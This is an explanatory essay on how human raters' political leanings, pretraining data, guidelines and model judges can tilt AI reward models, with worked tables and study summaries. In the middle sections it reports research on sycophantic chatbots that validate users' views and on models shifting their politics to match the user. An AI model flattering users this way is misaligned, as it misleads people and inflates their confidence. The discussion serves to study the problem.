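Solving for the difference in rewards shows that it equals the log odds of choosing A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose two answers about the minimum wage, A and B, are equally accurate and well written, but A leans left and B leans right. Left-leaning raters choose A 80 per cent of the time, and right-leaning raters choose it 30 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the panel leans left, the panel as a whole chooses A 65 per cent of the time, and the reward gap between A and B is 0.62. If the panel is evenly split, it chooses A 55 per cent of the time, and the gap falls to 0.20.

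The last step of training can enlarge this gap. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward). β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its original behaviour to increase reward. The table is for a model that was originally equally likely to give either answer.

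| Left-leaning share of panel | Raters choosing A | Reward gap | Model gives A when β = 1 | Model gives A when β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 30% | 1% |

With strong training, a panel that prefers A about two times in three produces a model that almost always gives A. Even the balanced panel produces a noticeable tilt towards A, because in this example left-leaning raters favour A more strongly than right-leaning raters favour B. A developer who saw only the 55 per cent figure could not tell whether it came from this difference between raters or from A being a slightly better answer.

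One biased choice does little harm, because a reward model learns patterns from thousands of comparisons. But if raters favor left-leaning answers across hundreds of political questions, the model can learn to score such answers higher in general. Collecting more ratings from the same panel would reinforce that pattern.

### Toxic posts and raters' attitudes

The best-known evidence on raters' politics comes from people labelling toxic language. Websites use these labels to train automatic moderators. In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans on a website where people do small tasks for pay. Fifty-nine per cent were liberal and 29 per cent were conservative. Each person rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answered questions about their own attitudes. Five of the posts were prejudiced against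 Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords.

The table gives correlations between raters' attitudes and their ratings of the anti-Black posts.

| Rater's attitude | Rated the posts offensive | Rated the posts racist |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
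| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Raters' politics account for about a fifth of the variation in the racism ratings, and their scores on the scale of racist beliefs account for about a third. Conservatives rated the posts with swearwords as more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17), so they were not more lenient in general.

The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. It had 173 raters and 571 posts, with each post rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Conservatives again differed from liberals, rating posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Ratings of the anti-Black posts were still associated with raters' racist beliefs and views on the harm of hate speech, but not significantly with their politics. One reason may be that the study had far fewer raters and measured each attitude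 with a single question.

These correlations do not show political bias in the sense used for referees, because nobody varied the political direction of a post while keeping the rest the same. One of the anti-Black posts asked why there is no white history month. A conservative who calls it inoffensive may be excusing his own side or may define racism more narrowly. The scale of racist beliefs also counts denying racial inequality as a racist belief, so its correlation with the ratings is partly a correlation between two political opinions. A matched test would aim the same insult at a left-wing group in one version and a right-wing group in the other.

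In training a model, though, the label matters more than the reason for it. Sap and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores toxicity. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study.

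*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) tests more directly whether a model learns its raters' politics. The study had raters of known party label user comments on LGBTQ+ news, then trained separate models on the labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than raters from different parties did, but partisan differences remained. We would expect greater agreement even if the models had learned the whole partisan difference, because training on many people's labels averages out their individual quirks.

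### Volunteers who check facts

Birdwatch was a Twitter programme in which volunteers flagged misleading tweets, wrote notes explaining what was wrong and rated one another's notes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied it in a 2022 paper, *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*. According to Tech Policy Press, they combined Twitter's records of notes and ratings with the tweets, and estimated each volunteer's partisanship using methods from earlier research. They found that volunteers were more likely to flag tweets from the other side and to rate notes by their own side as helpful.

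The flags were still often right. MIT Sloan, where the three researchers worked, reports that they had professional fact-checkers evaluate 57 of the flagged tweets. For 86 per cent of the tweets, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading. Martel suggested that partisanship gives people a good incentive to check facts in the first place.

Volunteers who flag misleading tweets can produce a biased result even when every flag is correct. Suppose the left and the right each post 100 misleading tweets, and 100 volunteers each flag one from the side they oppose. If 70 volunteers lean left and 30 lean right, right-wing tweets will receive 70 flags and left-wing tweets 30. A model trained on these flags could learn that right-wing tweets are more often misleading.

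Paid raters usually judge whatever the company sends them, so they have less opportunity for this kind of bias. The finding about notes is more relevant to them, because rating a note's helpfulness is much like rating an answer. But the volunteers also chose which notes to rate, and the notes from the two sides may have differed in quality, which is the same problem as with journals' acceptance rates.

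### How partisans judge AI answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of how Americans perceive slant in AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). For 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans rated the slant as larger.

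The team also asked about the quality of the answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the research, Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and that Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans did. Political bias among referees would appear as the same interaction between the rater's politics and the slant of the work. Yet Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones of either kind. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions rather than answers that echo their own politics.

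This reassuring conclusion depends on what people regard as unslanted. Raters who agree with an answer may not notice its slant, so some of the answers they called neutral and rated highly may only have matched their own views. Two sets of experiments suggest that this happens. The first, reported in Messer's *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), consisted of three experiments with 513 people, who took it as a sign of objectivity when the slant of a system's output matched their own politics.

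The other set comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises their methods. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their opinion, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and covered abortion, immigration and health care. The third, with 1,183 participants, separated chatbots that supplied facts from those that only agreed or disagreed.

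People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and saw them as unbiased, but saw the ones that disagreed as highly biased. Agreement, rather than the choice of facts, explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to being repeatedly contradicted, which would be annoying on any subject.

Another part of his team's study better supports Hall's conclusion. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, users found the new answers less biased and rated them higher in quality. That comparison doesn't depend on which answers each reader considered slanted. However, the neutral answers also tended to give arguments from both sides, and readers might value a fuller answer whatever its politics.

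No published experiment seems to have recorded raters' politics, varied only the political direction of an answer and asked the raters to judge it under a developer's normal instructions. The chatbot experiments came close, but their participants were users giving opinions about their own conversations rather than raters applying guidelines. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write pairs of answers that match in length, tone and quality but argue for opposite sides, and ask each rater to choose between the answers in one pair. With about 400 raters from each political side, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between the two groups' choices.

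Raters who prefer agreement might teach a model to match each user's politics instead of giving it a fixed slant. This could happen if liberal raters write liberal-sounding questions and reward liberal answers, while conservative raters write conservative-sounding questions and reward conservative answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes models' tendency to agree with users to raters who prefer agreeable answers. It also cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models became less liberal when the prompt identified the user as conservative. A politically balanced panel would not prevent this, because both halves would be rewarding agreement.

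### Sources of slant other than raters

Most current models seem to lean left on political questionnaires. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a result that 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test. Earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues found that models leaned further right before developers fine-tuned them than afterwards. This doesn't show that raters caused the shift, because fine-tuning involves much more than raters' political preferences.

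*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on standard sets of human preferences, gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements. By itself, this result would fit the theory that raters had passed on their politics to the models.

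The team then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of model and four sets of facts on subjects such as school science and common knowledge. Eleven of the twelve combinations still favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left. A developer who finds this lean in a reward model therefore cannot assume that biased raters caused it.

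Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause of the lean but left it unexplained. Before training, they had removed political content, which made up about 2 per cent of one collection and under 1 per cent of the others. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a stylistic habit, such as using "not" more often. A simple model that counted short sequences of words reproduced the lean for one of the four collections but not clearly for the others.

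The results by topic do not fit very well with the explanation that the left-leaning statements scored higher because they were more accurate, at least on topics such as climate change. Among the reward models trained on facts, the average gap in favour of the left was only about 0.07 on climate change, but 0.23 on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. On the death penalty, the right-leaning statement scored 0.15 higher. These gaps are small if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a gap of 0.23 means preferring the left-leaning statement 56 per cent of the time. An older AI model, GPT-3.5, wrote the statements and may have made one side's case more skilfully, which also weakens the comparison.

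Pretraining text is another possible source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in the pretraining data of three model families as in their post-training data. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises the same research as finding mostly left-leaning data. This is hard to reconcile with Santurkar's finding that models lean further right before fine-tuning, though a count of documents and a model's answers to a questionnaire measure different things.

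Christian and colleagues show that pretraining can affect a reward model even when the ratings stay the same. They examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two of these came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one ranked versions of "Love" highest. Across many questions, the Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and the Gemma models to words about relationships, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. This is not evidence of partisan slant, since freedom and love don't belong to the left or the right, but a partisan slant could persist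 in the same way.

Written guidelines matter too. Two companies with the same raters will get different models if one tells them to prefer answers with arguments from both sides and the other tells them to reward a direct answer. Sap and colleagues note that many toxicity-labelling projects gave raters detailed definitions, and that some picked raters for their liberal views. Checking the raters' votes afterwards would not undo these choices by researchers.

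Differences between companies suggest that such choices have large effects. Digital Trends describes a 2026 Washington Post test in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides' arguments more than 90 per cent of the time. The Post limited answers to 30 words and had a reporter score them, according to an account reprinted in Jewish World Review. The limit left little room for balance, but it applied to both companies' models. Raters' politics could explain a gap this large only if the two companies used very different panels. Different instructions seem a simpler explanation, though the test could not show which explanation was correct.

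### When models do the rating

Developers also use models as raters, because a model can score thousands of answers quickly and follow a long list of rules. A model has no party affiliation, but it may have learned a political slant in training, and researchers disagree about how well models judge political content.

*AI's Political Architecture* describes studies from late 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias in their own systems. Both companies assembled political prompts and had a model score their systems' answers. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias, and Anthropic tested for even-handedness and released its code so that others could repeat its test. Hall calls the studies thoughtful but objects that a model may fail to detect a bias it shares. He adds that models' scores often differ from Americans' perceptions and that the public has little reason to trust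 a company that grades itself.

Some evidence counts against his first objection. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used five models to score the partisanship of 250 news segments that people had already coded. The models' scores accounted for 75 to 84 per cent of the variation in people's average scores. Three commercial models with different reported political leanings did about equally well, so a model's own leaning apparently didn't make its scoring much worse.

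But a close correlation can hide a constant error. A model that placed every segment slightly too far to the left would still put them in the right order. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of error with news articles, as models frequently classified neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19 per cent of far-left content but only 2 per cent of far-right content. If a developer used such a model to reward neutrality, it would mark down answers that people consider neutral and push the trained system to the right.

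Models can also introduce a political pattern that human raters don't show. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for comments on German political parties' TikTok videos. Models labelled 25 to 38 per cent of comments on the centre-right CDU/CSU's videos as anti-immigrant, a higher share than for the far-right AfD (22 to 30 per cent). Among the 5,000 comments that people labelled, the rate was 19 to 26 per cent and roughly the same for each party.

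When the same project split one broad question into two narrower ones, the models labelled 7 to 10 percentage points fewer comments as anti-immigrant, but the order of the parties stayed the same. Narrow questions may still help human raters, since in the 1975 experiment the paper's finding affected referees' verdicts more than most of their ratings on individual criteria.

### Which findings about referees apply to raters

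Referees are specialists, but raters are often members of the public, so the psychology experiments are in one respect a better guide to raters. The meta-analysis of 51 experiments on partisan bias mostly covered ordinary Americans judging political information, which is close to what some raters do. A rater without specialist knowledge also knows less that would help them decide whether an unfamiliar claim is true, and may rely more on whether it sounds right.

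Raters have less at stake than Mahoney's behaviourists or an ethics board, because their careers don't depend on whether a chatbot supports rent control. They may worry more that the company will stop sending them work if their choices differ too often from the guidelines or from other raters' choices. That worry could restrain a partisan rater on a balanced panel, but on a lopsided one it would encourage everyone to follow the majority.

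Instructions and time limits may have opposite effects on raters' bias. A company can give raters detailed rules and check whether they follow them, which journals seldom do with referees. But a rater may spend minutes on an item, while a referee would spend hours on a paper. With so little time to look for flaws in answers they dislike, raters may be biased less by uneven scrutiny than referees are, and more by a quick preference for answers they agree with. Referees must also explain their verdicts to an editor, who can dismiss weak objections, whereas a reward model may be trained only on the rater's choice.

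Only one person or a few may rate a pair of AI answers, about as many as referee a manuscript. But raters' choices on one question influence how a model answers many others, whereas a biased referee affects one paper at a time.

The logic of the matched-manuscript experiment applies fully to raters, including the need to measure whether the effect of a text's political direction depends on the rater's politics. We can learn very little about raters from surveys of what professors would do to a conservative colleague or from the ethics boards' decisions. Results-blind review has no direct equivalent for raters, because they have to judge an answer's conclusion along with the rest of it.

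### Balancing panels and requiring agreement

A company can deal with political skew more easily than a journal can, because it can recruit raters from the whole population. But it first has to know their politics. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers record raters' attitudes and demographics and publish them with the data. In their first study, raters answered the attitude questions after labelling the posts. This order makes sense because people who have just stated their party may rate more like partisans.

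A company that knows its raters' politics can recruit a balanced panel or give more weight to the smaller group. Reweighting the 70/30 panel in the earlier example would lower the share choosing A from 65 to 55 per cent. It would also make the estimate less precise, because 1,000 ratings from that panel would carry as much information as about 840 from an evenly split one. With a panel as lopsided as social psychology, where 6 per cent are conservative, 1,000 ratings would carry only as much as about 230.

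A panel of raters balanced by party may still be unbalanced in other ways. In the first toxicity study, attitudes to race and hate speech predicted racism ratings better than politics did, so two panels with the same number of conservatives could still produce different labels. The right balance also depends on who the system is for. An equal split between Democrats and Republicans has little relevance for users in Norway, and even in the United States it leaves out people who support neither party.

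A stricter remedy is to accept a judgement only when raters from opposing camps agree. Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, adopted a rule like this, showing a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Applied to AI answers, the rule would keep only the choices that both sides make and discard those that split raters along political lines.

This method needs many raters to work well. Suppose a company accepts a choice only if most raters in each camp make it. Answers A and B are the equally good political pair from before. In a second pair, C is correct and D contains a mistake. One camp chooses C 85 per cent of the time, and the other chooses it 75 per cent of the time.

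| Raters per camp | Political pair: both camps choose A | Political pair: both choose B | Second pair: both choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 8% | 79% |
| 15 | 5% | 0.4% | 98% |

With three raters per camp, the rule discards nearly three-quarters of political pairs like this one. A wins 70 per cent of the pairs that remain, compared with 55 per cent of individual ratings from a balanced panel. A company that trained only on these choices would have fewer biased labels, but those labels would lean further left on average. With fifteen raters per camp, the rule discards almost all the political pairs, but each comparison requires thirty people.

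Agreement between camps also isn't the same as accuracy. If one side rejects a well-established fact, the rule will discard the correct answer along with the partisan ones. Hall similarly thinks neutrality suits questions about values but not questions where the evidence is overwhelming. For factual questions, a company could have specialists check the answer against evidence and use the agreement rule only for tone and balance. Someone would still have to decide which questions are factual, and partisans may disagree about that too.
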